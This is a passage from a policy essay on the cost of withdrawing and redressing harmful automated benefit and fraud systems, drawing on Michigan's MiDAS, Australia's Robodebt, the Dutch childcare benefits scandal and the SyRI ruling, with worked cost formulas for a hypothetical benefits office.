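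The same reply also describes the opposite failure. In April 2020 a developer's programming error let some first payments go out before a fraud check had run. For almost two months the agency also had no investigations division, because it had moved the staff to claims work. A consultant estimated that Michigan paid $2.7–2.8 billion on claims that probably involved stolen identities, nearly all of it in the first 90 days of the pandemic. The error accounts for only part of that sum, but it shows that removing an automated check is not always the cautious choice.

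Michigan's governor responded in 2021 by forbidding the agency to suspend its fraud screening software without a department director's approval. A bill introduced in 2025 would go further and require the agency to run such software continuously, apart from brief interruptions for maintenance, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 5098* (2025). If the bill passed and the software started accusing innocent people, the agency would have to break the law or let the accusations continue. A safer rule would let the agency stop the software immediately as long as trained staff took over the checks.

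The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency signed a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte for a new system, MiUI, in April 2023. According to the agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023), it expected to pay about $78 million over ten years and to have the system fully working in two. MiUI reportedly took over employers' taxes in February 2026. It took over benefits on 9 November 2026, about 18 months later than planned and more than 11 years after the agency had stopped the automatic accusations.

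Even for a planned change, the agency closed its website, phone lines and offices for a week while it moved the records (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*). It warned people who had not confirmed their eligibility beforehand that their payments might be late, but let them confirm it afterwards for the weeks they had missed. It also permanently closed the telephone system for confirming eligibility and stopped taking new claims by phone, so if MiUI fails, claimants have one less way to reach the agency.

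A week is short compared with the delays that followed another Michigan system change that year. Some taxpayers waited months for refunds after the state Treasury moved to new software, according to *Lawmakers grill Michigan Treasury over tax refund delays* (James, 2026).

Legal claims took nearly as long as the replacement. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed, but this only returned what it had taken. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue Michigan for damages when its officials violated their constitutional rights, and that September the legislature set aside $20 million for a class action. A court approved the settlement in January 2024. It averages less than $7,000 each for about 3,000 people, before any legal fees. The Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud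 suit* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. Anyone who had lost money only before that date got nothing from it.

The settlement is clearly a cost of MiDAS's misalignment. So is the staff time spent reviewing more than 60,000 findings, though the state gave no figure for it. The replacement system and the refunds should not be added to that cost, because Michigan would have needed a new system by the 2020s anyway and the refunded money was never the state's.

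### Functions that can be switched off separately

MiDAS was expensive to replace, but the agency's director could order an end to the system's automatic accusations because payments and taxes did not depend on them. An organisation can easily remove a harmful function only if it can separate that function from what the service needs.

MiDAS's functions were only partly separated. When legislators proposed stricter procedures for accusing people of fraud, the House Fiscal Agency pointed out that the state would have to pay programmers to rewrite parts of MiDAS, because it did not distinguish fraud decisions from other decisions. The unemployment agency could stop deciding fraud cases automatically, but it could not easily treat them differently from other cases. Collections ran separately, with no link back to the decisions, so they continued after the automatic decisions stopped.

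The model office's problem with irregular earnings shows how much separability can be worth. Let *s* be the cost of removing one function, *r* the cost of replacing the whole system, *t* the years until the replacement works and *d* the net damage per year until then. If the office keeps the AI running in the meantime, separability saves

*r* + *t* × *d* − *s*.

For the unprepared office, *r* is $6.4 million, *t* is half a year and *d* is $20 million, so removing the whole AI costs $16.4 million. If the office can instead spend $200,000 on a software change that sends claims with irregular earnings straight to its 40 caseworkers, as in the earlier example of a partial withdrawal, it saves $16.2 million and nobody has to wait longer. If the replacement took three and a half years, as Michigan's did from contract to launch, the damage in the meantime would come to $70 million.

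A learned AI is harder to divide than a set of logic trees. One model may read a claimant's documents, estimate their income, judge whether they are lying and write the letter. Nobody can remove just its tendency to flag builders as dishonest from the network. But the office can separate the functions outside the model by running each as a separate request, with its own access rights, and storing each result in a separate field. The payment software would read the income estimate but never the fraud score. The office could then revoke the AI's permission to judge honesty and still use it to read payslips. This costs more to run, and it does not help if the model misreads the payslips.

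The office can check the design by switching off one function at a time for a day. If payments stop when the fraud score is missing, the functions are not separate. The office should also check the systems that act on its decisions, since in Michigan the demands for money continued after the decisions behind them no longer stood.

### Planning the end at the beginning

Statement 40 of Australia's technical standard for AI in government requires agencies to create a decommissioning plan that identifies which components they will shut down, disable, reuse or repurpose, and why. The agency must also analyse how decommissioning would affect its operations and the people involved, including dependencies and alternatives that would keep the service going. It must tell staff, partners and users about the schedule and what will replace the system.

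A plan like this would have helped in Michigan. A list of components would have separated fraud decisions from collections, and an analysis of dependencies would probably have shown that collections would continue. But the statement's criteria do not require a budget. An agency could also meet them by writing the plan when it is ready to retire the system, which is too late to keep experienced staff or negotiate a better contract.

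In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also asks organisations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely, without creating new risks. In another item, it asks them to assign responsibility for replacing, disengaging or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. This second item fits misalignment better than the Australian text because it makes the system's behaviour a reason to act. The framework is voluntary and sets no money aside either.

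### Funds and bonds

Owners of nuclear plants and mines have long had to secure the money for closing them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor owners to show that they can pay for decommissioning. Most do this by paying into a trust fund while the plant earns money, and they cannot spend the fund on anything else. Before it starts mining, a US coal company has to post a bond large enough for the regulator to restore the land if the company doesn't. The regulator releases the bond in stages as the land recovers.

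Both arrangements deal with the temptation that arises because an operator takes the profits early and faces the cleanup late, when it may have no money or no longer exist. An office that deploys AI is in a similar position because it saves on salaries from the first month but may not discover any harm until much later.

A nuclear-style fund would grow too slowly for AI. A reactor runs for decades, and its owner knows that it will eventually close. If the model office paid a tenth of its $10 million yearly saving into a fund, it would have only $1 million after one year and would need more than six years to collect $6.4 million. A harmful AI might have to be removed within that first year. The coal bond suits AI better because the full amount is available from the start.

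The cost of withdrawing an AI is also harder to estimate than the cost of decommissioning a reactor. Engineers can measure how much concrete a reactor contains, but an office's dependence on its AI changes each time it lets a caseworker go or connects another system. The amount the office must secure should therefore rise with the AI's workload. If the rate were $400 per claim the AI decides each month, the model office would have to secure $6.4 million for 16,000 claims, but $1.6 million for a first launch with 4,000.

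A guarantee is useful only if the guarantor can pay. Some US states let large coal companies promise to pay for restoration without posting collateral. When several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, regulators worried that taxpayers would have to pay. An AI supplier's promise would have the same weakness, because finding out that its model is misaligned could ruin the supplier just as its customers ask for the money.

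### Who should pay

The office that deploys the AI should pay the costs that every retirement involves, such as moving data and restoring staff, because it receives the savings and decides how much to depend on the system. Making it pay in advance also corrects the price comparison at the time of purchase, when an AI deployment that can't be reversed would otherwise look cheaper than it is.

In Michigan the agency alone controlled the logic trees, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code. It would have been unfair to charge FAST for faults in rules it did not choose. With a learned AI, however, the developer controls the training that produces the behaviour, and the buyer often cannot inspect it, so the developer should have to post a bond for faults that come from training. The developer will add the bond's cost to its price, but one whose model is easier to test or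 replace could offer a smaller bond and charge less.

Deciding who caused a fault can take years. The plaintiffs sued FAST and CSG over MiDAS. More than five years after the agency ended the automatic decisions, a federal court was still considering whether those companies shared responsibility. Claimants cannot wait that long, so the office's fund should pay first and recover the money from the developer later.

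The fund also needs protection from the government that owns it. Michigan had a large fund connected to MiDAS, but the money came from penalties, so the fund grew fastest when the system accused the most people. The legislature also used $10 million of it to balance the state budget. Grants can also be withdrawn. In October 2026, Michigan and 13 other states sued the US Department of Labor for taking back money meant for improving their unemployment systems (Hedin, 2026, *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*). An independent trustee should hold the fund, and payments into it should depend on how much work the AI does, not on how many people it penalises.

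Even with a full fund, the office cannot hire experienced caseworkers at short notice. It should therefore be allowed to spend the interest, while the AI is still running, to keep former caseworkers trained and on call. At 4% a year, $6.4 million earns about $256,000, which is more than the $170,000 it costs to keep 60 of them ready.

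## Correcting decisions already made, and what happened in Australia

After the model office withdraws its AI, the caseworkers it calls back have to deal with the AI's old decisions as well as new claims. In law, a refusal or a debt is normally a decision of the office, whatever software produced it, so withdrawing the AI does not cancel it. The office goes on withholding the benefit or collecting the debt until the office, a tribunal or a court sets the decision aside. Appeals correct only some of these decisions, because a tribunal usually rules only on the case of the person who appealed.

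Redress means correcting wrong decisions and compensating the people they harmed. It takes five steps:

1. Find the people affected, including those who have moved, stopped claiming or died.
2. Decide each case again, or cancel all the decisions at once.
3. Repay what the office took or withheld.
4. Compensate people for what they lost as a result, such as a home or their health.
5. Correct what other organisations did because they relied on the decision, such as a debt collector's demands or a fraud flag copied into another agency's records.

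### How much work a detection lag creates

Suppose the model office stops its AI 24 months after the first wrongful refusal. By then the AI has made 384,000 decisions. The 40 caseworkers would need 96 months, or eight years, to decide them all again, even if they did nothing else. In general, the number of months is

*L* × *a* × *f* / *c*,

where *L* is the detection lag in months, *a* the number of decisions the AI makes each month, *f* the share that needs review and *c* the number of cases the reviewers can decide each month.

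The office has the most control over *f*. If 10% of the decisions went against the claimant and the logs identify them, the office has 38,400 cases to review, which would take 9.6 months. Each further month the AI runs then adds about 12 days of review, compared with four months if the logs don't identify those decisions.

The search has to cover approvals as well as refusals, because the AI may have approved a claim but awarded $200 a month too little. The estimate also assumes that an old case takes no longer than a new one, which is optimistic if the claimant has to find payslips from two years ago. While caseworkers review 38,400 old cases, 38,400 new ones go undecided, so the office needs separate staff for the review.

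Better monitoring can reveal harm sooner, but it does little to shorten the time until someone with the power to stop the system accepts that there is a problem and acts. In Australia, government lawyers raised the central fault in Robodebt before the scheme had produced any debts, and it then ran for more than four years.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had long checked the income people declared against tax records. It picked out about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies. A compliance officer reviewed each one and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

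Robodebt removed most of this work. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces its overview. The software divided the income an employer had reported to the tax office evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer gave, which was often the whole year. If the average was higher than a person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.

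Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second. The software spreads that income evenly across the year, at A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200.

| Per fortnight | Half with work | Half without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
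| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit claimed and paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$200 | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,200, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$5,720, even though the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and the department had occasionally used it before, often after the person had agreed that it matched their real income. But many people claim income support because their earnings are unsteady. The Royal Commission's expert on averaging explained on Austaxpolicy that it suits students especially badly, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department had evidence of the problem from the start. In 2014 its own analysis found that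 just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount a person calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage includes small differences, which still matter because a demand for money has to state the right amount.

### Who had to prove what

Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof from compliance officers, who used to establish whether a debt existed, to recipients, who had to prove that it didn't. This sometimes required payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

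People who answered could still end up with a false debt. The letter asked them to confirm their income online, and many did so because the yearly total was correct. Nobody warned them that the software would spread that total over the year. The department also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Others never answered, often because the department had written to an old address. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact. The Royal Commission concluded from this that 60% of the planned reviews would produce probably inaccurate debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Like MiDAS in Michigan, the system raised debts against people who didn't respond. The department's software then generated most of the notices ordering the tax office and banks to hand over people's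 money.

### Four years and four months

The Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, according to the federal judgment that approved the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Its detection lag was therefore about 52 months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warn that averaging may not comply with the law |
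| February 2015 | Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signs a brief that mentions a need for new legislation |
| March 2015 | The proposal goes to Cabinet ministers without any mention of averaging, and states that no legislation is needed |
| About July 2015 | The department raises the first debts, with staff still handling the cases |
| September 2016 | The online system goes into full use and sends 20,000 letters a week |
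| January 2017 | News reports describe false debts and a young man's suicide |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reports that the system's debts are accurate |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice finds averaging unlawful, and officials never have it completed |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same view |
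| 19 November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaged income alone |

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had not asked why the need for legislation had disappeared, and so had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding.

The online system sent as many letters in a week as officers had once reviewed files in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people. Stopping then could have spared somewhat less than three quarters of the roughly 433,000 people eventually affected, since the earlier, staffed version had already raised some of the debts. The scheme ran for 52 months, about 34 of them after the fault was public knowledge.

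Several safeguards failed in those months. The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was legal, and officials supplied a new in-house opinion that cited no supporting law or court case. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, officials sent it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Ministers then used the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Appeals did even less to stop the averaging. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases but kept averaging other people's income. An appeal by the department might have led to a published ruling, but it did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. After Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, government lawyers advised in 2019 that averaging could not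 establish it. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping this would end the case.

Correcting individual cases can keep a faulty system running, because the people most likely to win a general ruling are repaid before they can get one. An agency that loses several appeals on the same ground should have to either appeal the ruling or apply it to everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify such decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

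Beach also blames moral hazard, since ministers and officials could take large risks with the scheme while others bore the consequences. Beach expects AI to magnify such risks.

### Refunds and the first settlement

The November 2019 announcement left existing debts in place. People with averaged debts began a class action the same day. In May 2020, the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the part of the case about money it had wrongly taken. The government then promised to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It paid most refunds in late 2020, about a year after the announcement, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*.

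The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the first settlement, approved in June 2021, provided A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds. The government paid it out in September 2022. It calculated simple interest for each day a person had been without their money, then shared out the remainder in proportion. A$112 million averages less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had repaid something.

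This method was quick because it needed only the dates and amounts in the government's records. But someone who had repaid A$1,000 without much trouble received the same amount as someone who had repaid A$1,000 over the same period and had a breakdown.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled. The documents supported the more serious claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. Two members of the class action applied to reopen the settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to pay more before the case was heard. Beach approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The government did not admit liability.

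If an agency settles with the people it harmed before an independent inquiry has established what the agency knew, they may accept too little compensation. The agency can still pay early if it treats the payment as an instalment and doesn't ask people to give up later claims.

### The second settlement

People who repaid more than they owed can claim A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than they owed, can claim A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment instead, which can pay up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm, up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, and an amount with no fixed limit for financial loss.

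The individual route puts much of the burden of proof back on the people Robodebt harmed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told them that a claim for illness needs material from a medical practitioner, and that they might have to pay to gather evidence. One person objected that many victims had been too poor at the time to see a doctor. Beach expects the administrators to be sensible about missing documents.

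People also had to register, and Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 did. Beach puts the registration rate at around 34% and suggests that some people may not have registered because they struggle with bureaucracy. The rate is close to the 40% who made contact in the 2015 trials. The two figures measure different things, but in both cases most people did not respond. An agency that already knows whom it harmed and by how much should pay the basic amount without waiting for an application. Any compensation left over at the end of the Australian scheme goes back to the government, so the government saves money when people don't claim.

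Beach had evidence that the administrators would finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. By 21 October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave March 2027 for the last fixed payments and said individual payments would *start* in mid-2028. By then, someone with one of the first debts will have waited about 13 years.

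Part of this delay arises because the fund is a fixed sum of A$475 million. The administrators have to assess every claim before they know whether they can pay them all in full, even though it is estimated that they can pay close to 100%. If the government had agreed to cover any shortfall, the administrators could have paid each claim as soon as they decided it.

### What the published totals count

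The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The court's figures add up to the same amount, but much of it is money the government never had.

| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Debts collected and refunded | 751 |
| Debts never collected, then cancelled | 1,012 |
| First settlement | 112 |
| Second settlement: compensation | 475 |
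| Second settlement: legal costs and administration, at most | 73.5 |
| Total | 2,423.5 |

The first two rows add up to the A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts. Adding the first settlement gives almost A$1.9 billion, which is consistent with the "more than $1.8 billion" that SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* gives for the earlier payout. The government has refunded or agreed to pay about A$1.41 billion in cash, A$660 million more than it took. It had expected the wider package of measures, mostly Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

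Some news reports make the robo-debt totals easy to misread. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* lists A$751 million in refunds alongside A$1.76 billion in withdrawn claims, but the A$1.76 billion includes the A$751 million. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* (2025) describes A$1.76 billion as the amount recovered, when it is the amount demanded. The Royal Commission's totals, A$746 million refunded and A$1.751 billion written off, are slightly lower than the court's.

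Counts of victims vary more. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number at more than 500,000. The court's figure of 433,000 covers only people against whom the government asserted an unlawful debt. The higher figure may include people who received a letter and had to prove their income but never had an averaged debt, and who get nothing from either settlement.

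### Cancelling everything or reviewing each case

Australia cancelled the averaged debts as a group, while Michigan reviewed more than 60,000 fraud findings one by one and kept about 30% of them. Reviewing each case avoids giving money to people who were not entitled to it. But officers checked 20,000 files a year before Robodebt, and at that rate it would have taken them more than 21 years to review 433,000 people. Reviewing each case would also have repeated the original unfairness, because many people no longer had their payslips.

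A group cancellation is easiest to justify when the same legal fault affects every decision. The government had no right to collect a debt it could not prove, even from someone who had received too much. The Royal Commission noted that nobody knows how many genuine overpayments were too small to cover the cost of recovering them.

Wrongful refusals are harder to correct as a group. Cancelling a debt settles the matter, but cancelling a refusal only leaves the claimant without a decision. The model office has to grant the claim or decide it again. Let *w* be the share of refusals that were wrong, *B* the average amount at stake, *r* the cost of reviewing one case, *t* the average number of months by which a review delays payment, and *h* the value of sparing a wrongly refused person one month's wait. Granting every claim is better when

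(1 − *w*) × *B* < *r* + *w* × *t* × *h*.

The left side is the money that goes to ineligible people, and the right side is the cost of the review and the delay. Suppose $3,000 is at stake in each case. Each review costs about $52 in salary, and reviewing all the cases takes 9.6 months, which delays payment by 4.8 months on average. If the office values a month's wait at $130, it should grant all the claims when more than 81% of the refusals were wrong. If the claimants have no other income and the office values a month's wait at $500, the threshold falls to about 55%.

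The office can estimate *w* quickly, because its 40 caseworkers can review 300 randomly chosen refusals in less than two days. If 85% of those are wrong, the true share is probably within four percentage points of 85%. The office should sample claims with irregular earnings separately, because it may find that it should grant all of those and review the rest.

The administrators of the second Robodebt settlement expect to spend about A$57 million, or around A$455 for each person who registered. Examining everyone's losses in detail would cost far more, which is hard to justify when the compensation is A$1,000 or A$1,750. A small flat payment with an optional assessment is therefore a reasonable compromise, as long as the flat payment is easy to accept.

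### A larger flat payment in the Netherlands

In December 2020, the Dutch government promised each recognised victim of the childcare benefits scandal a much larger flat payment of €30,000, whatever their actual loss. The parliamentary inquiry counted about 26,000 wrongly accused families, far fewer than the 433,000 people affected by Robodebt, but the tax authority often demanded tens of thousands of euros from a single family.

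That amount was generous for some families and inadequate for others. It was also too large to pay without checking who qualified, and nearly 70,000 parents applied. While officials worked through the applications, families with larger losses had to wait for a further assessment of their full losses. The government first set aside about €500 million for redress, but the expected cost later rose to several billion. In early 2025, an official committee was still advising the government on how to speed up the process.

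The Dutch experience suggests separating urgent help from full compensation. The tax authority could have cancelled the disputed debts and immediately paid a few thousand euros to everyone its own records identified, then assessed larger losses. Some people would have received money by mistake, but families facing eviction would not have had to wait for officials to decide who counted as a victim.

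### Harm that money does not undo

The Royal Commission knew of several people who died by suicide after the government accused them of owing money under Robodebt. TRT World reports at least three known cases. Individual deaths may have led to internal reviews, but none led either department to examine the scheme as a whole.

The second settlement lets some bereaved people claim for the first time. They must show that they were close to the person who died, that the debt materially contributed to the death, and that the death contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness of their own. Two mothers whose sons had died spoke at the hearing. Beach approved the settlement as fair but wrote that no amount of money could be adequate.

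Felicity Button, one of the leaders of the class action, told SBS that others had gone through divorce and bankruptcy or developed lasting mental illness. In the Netherlands, Frimpong reports more than 1,600 cases in which youth protection services removed children from affected families. That figure does not show how many removals the false accusations caused. Even where a false accusation did lead to a removal, the tax authority cannot reverse it by correcting its files. A court has to decide what is best for the child now, and a child removed at three may have lived elsewhere for years.

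Some remedies other than money help a little. The first Robodebt settlement included court declarations that some of the government's decisions were invalid, which gave people official confirmation that they had not cheated. An agency can also write to each person to confirm that they did not cheat, and send a copy to every organisation that acted on the accusation.

It is better to prevent such damage while people are still disputing a decision. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency generally not collect a debt during a review or dispute. The model office could apply the same idea to refusals by continuing to pay existing claimants until a person has heard their appeal. If 500 people a month appealed, each received $600 a month and an appeal took two months, this would cost at most $600,000 a month, and less if many were eligible. The office would also see the cost of its AI's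 refusals in its own accounts within weeks.

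## Getting a system stopped for good, and what happened in the Netherlands

A harmful system stops when someone knows about the harm, has the power to end it and wants to. In the model office, different people meet these conditions. Claimants with irregular earnings know that the AI refuses them and want it to stop, but they can't stop it. The head of the office could switch it off but mainly sees the $10 million a year it saves. A court could also stop it and has no stake in the savings, but it learns of the harm only if somebody sues. Robodebt and MiDAS both kept running long after officials had received warnings about them.

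### Sixty-one cancelled systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found these by asking experts in different countries and searching news reports and official documents. They studied 12 of the systems in depth and interviewed 23 people.

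Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that were in use when governments cancelled them. Nine systems ended after a trial and three during development. In the other 18 cases, authorities adopted bans or moratoriums in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

| Factor in the cancellation | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society criticised it or protested | 26 |
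| The media investigated it critically | 24 |
| Someone took legal action | 19 |
| The government worried about privacy, fairness or discrimination | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| The government had concerns about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The supplier stopped offering it | 3 |

The factors total 147, or about 2.4 per system. Outside pressure seems to matter most once a system is running. Of the 31 systems cancelled after they went into use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge, and critical media coverage played a part in 17.

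Redden and colleagues could find only cancellations that left a public trace. They probably missed agencies that dropped a system quietly, so the table may exaggerate the role of the press. They also had no comparison group of systems that stayed in use. If journalists criticised those just as often, bad press may have little effect on whether a system is cancelled.

### Forty campaigns to end an algorithm

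*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, including failures. The researchers found the cases through incident databases, earlier research and conversations with activists and academics. In 24 cases an organisation abandoned the algorithm, and in the other 16 it was still in use when they wrote. They built a timeline for each case and found six phases, which can repeat or occur in a different order. All six appear in the case of RUGS, an algorithm Arkansas used to allocate home care to people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

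1. Discovery: people learn that the system exists or does harm. RUGS sharply cut the hours of care that many people with chronic disabilities received.
2. Diagnosis: critics investigate how it works. Nobody in the state government could explain to one recipient why the hours had fallen.
3. Dissemination: critics tell a wider public. Legal advocates and the media took up the case.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds. The recipient had asked the state to turn RUGS off and go back to human assessment, but state officials resisted.
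5. Decision: the owner or an authority keeps, repairs or abandons the system. A state court invalidated RUGS, and the state abandoned it after about three years.
6. Death: the owner moves away from the system and people seek redress. Officials scrambled to find another way to allocate care, for example by training human assessors.

Arkansas also had to pay a $460,000 settlement, but only to three plaintiffs. Hundreds of people with similar cuts received nothing. The developer, interRAI, paid nothing either, so the case gave it little reason to change what it sold to other states.

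Johnson and colleagues identify seven factors that affect whether an algorithm falls and how quickly:

- whether the people it affects use it themselves or are only its subjects
- what its owner says it is for
- how much else depends on it
- whether the owner announced it in advance
- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether lawmakers and regulators are willing to act, and who is liable for harm

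A benefits AI does badly on several of these. People who use a chatbot can see its answers and publish them, while a claimant may not know that software made the decision. Other work also depends on a benefits AI, as it did on RUGS. Early notice can help with testing, as it did in Missouri, where legal aid groups, researchers and nurses estimated a home-care algorithm's effects on 1,200 patients before the state introduced it.

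Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop them. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press investigation, although the department had worked on the pilot for four years. Courts and regulators took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid spent more than 2,000 hours of work and $40,000 in expert fees to secure a settlement.

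A long lawsuit is expensive for the people it is meant to protect. The model office's harmful AI causes a net loss of $20 million a year, so three years of litigation would cost $60 million. A court could suspend the AI while it hears the lawsuit, which would cost $10 million a year in lost savings if the AI turned out to be harmless. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the AI is harmful is above one in three and the office has staff ready to take over. A claimant could meet that standard with evidence from a few hundred well-chosen cases, long before proving the full extent of the harm.

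When one customer stops using an algorithm, its supplier can still sell it to others. When Palo Alto dropped the predictive policing software PredPol, dozens of other US cities still had contracts. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software, and in 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol as abandoned because at least one customer abandoned it, so their figure of 24 is generous. They also chose cases with plenty of public documentation, which favours campaigns that attracted press coverage, and they don't measure how much each factor contributes.

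### Tools that survive their own failure

Half of the cancellations in Redden and colleagues' study involved doubts about whether the system worked, but this doesn't show that agencies usually drop systems that don't work. For a study published in 2026, Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto spent almost a year and a half observing a Finnish public-sector team developing a generative AI tool. The tool was meant to help claims specialists find their way through scattered, constantly changing guidance on benefits.

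The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration* identifies nine justifications that kept a project going even though its tool fell short on accuracy, precision and consistency. Five concerned the tool itself, which the team presented as efficient, cheap, fair, desirable and good for employees' well-being. The other four defended the process by praising speed, bold initiative and experimentation and by treating setbacks as normal. When the tool still didn't deliver, the team said success depended on changes in the organisation and on users' AI skills.

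This is one project, and its tool only advised specialists, so it is weak evidence about how agencies treat a system that harms claimants. But nobody on the team had to act in bad faith for the project to continue. People who have spent a year on a tool are unlikely to want to stop it, even though they know it well and have the power to do so.

The model office can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what would count as failure. It could write into the launch approval that the AI stops deciding claims with irregular earnings if its refusal rate on them stays at least five percentage points above the caseworkers' for a month. The team could still argue for an exception, but it would have to persuade someone outside the project.

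### How SyRI selected people

A Dutch court stopped SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) before anyone could show how well it worked. The government used the system to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. SyRI received its own legal basis in 2014 but grew out of earlier projects. In one that began in 2005, officials compared water consumption with housing records in 65 municipalities to check the living situation of people on social assistance.

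The judgment, Rechtbank Den Haag's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how a project worked:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for a particular project.
2. A separate organisation, the Benefits Intelligence Agency, linked their records and replaced names, addresses and identity numbers with codes.
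3. The software gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and flagged cases that scored above a threshold.
4. The agency restored the identities of the people flagged, and analysts at the ministry's inspectorate decided who was worth investigating.
5. The minister sent risk reports on those people to the bodies that had asked for the project.

SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, education and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that didn't qualify. The law's drafters gave examples of what might look suspicious, such as a bank balance that grew exponentially in a year, or someone who rented several lock-up garages and registered several vehicles in a short time, but the actual indicators were secret. The ministry told AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy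 group, that publishing them would show lawbreakers which data to concentrate on (quoted in *High-Risk Citizens*, by AlgorithmWatch).

A risk report could start an investigation but could not justify a penalty by itself. The minister could keep it for up to two years, and the agencies had to remove other data from SyRI within two years. Nobody had to tell the person concerned that a report existed.

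From 2015, the government started only five SyRI projects: two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem. It used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas.

### Why the court struck it down

A group of civil society organisations sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union FNV joined them. The court based its ruling of 5 February 2020 on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a government interfere with private life only if the law allows it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The government must therefore strike a fair balance between its aim and the harm to people's privacy.

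The court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need and that the state could use new technology for it. It also rejected the claimants' argument that SyRI's poor results made the system unnecessary. SyRI failed because of its weak safeguards:

- Neither the court nor the people affected could check the risk model. The state said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but it would not show the tree to the judges.
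- People didn't know that the government had processed their data, so they could not challenge it.
- SyRI might have linked low income or a migration background with fraud, and nobody outside could tell whether the government had prevented this.
- No independent body examined a whole project in advance. Each agency only checked whether its own data was necessary, and the steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

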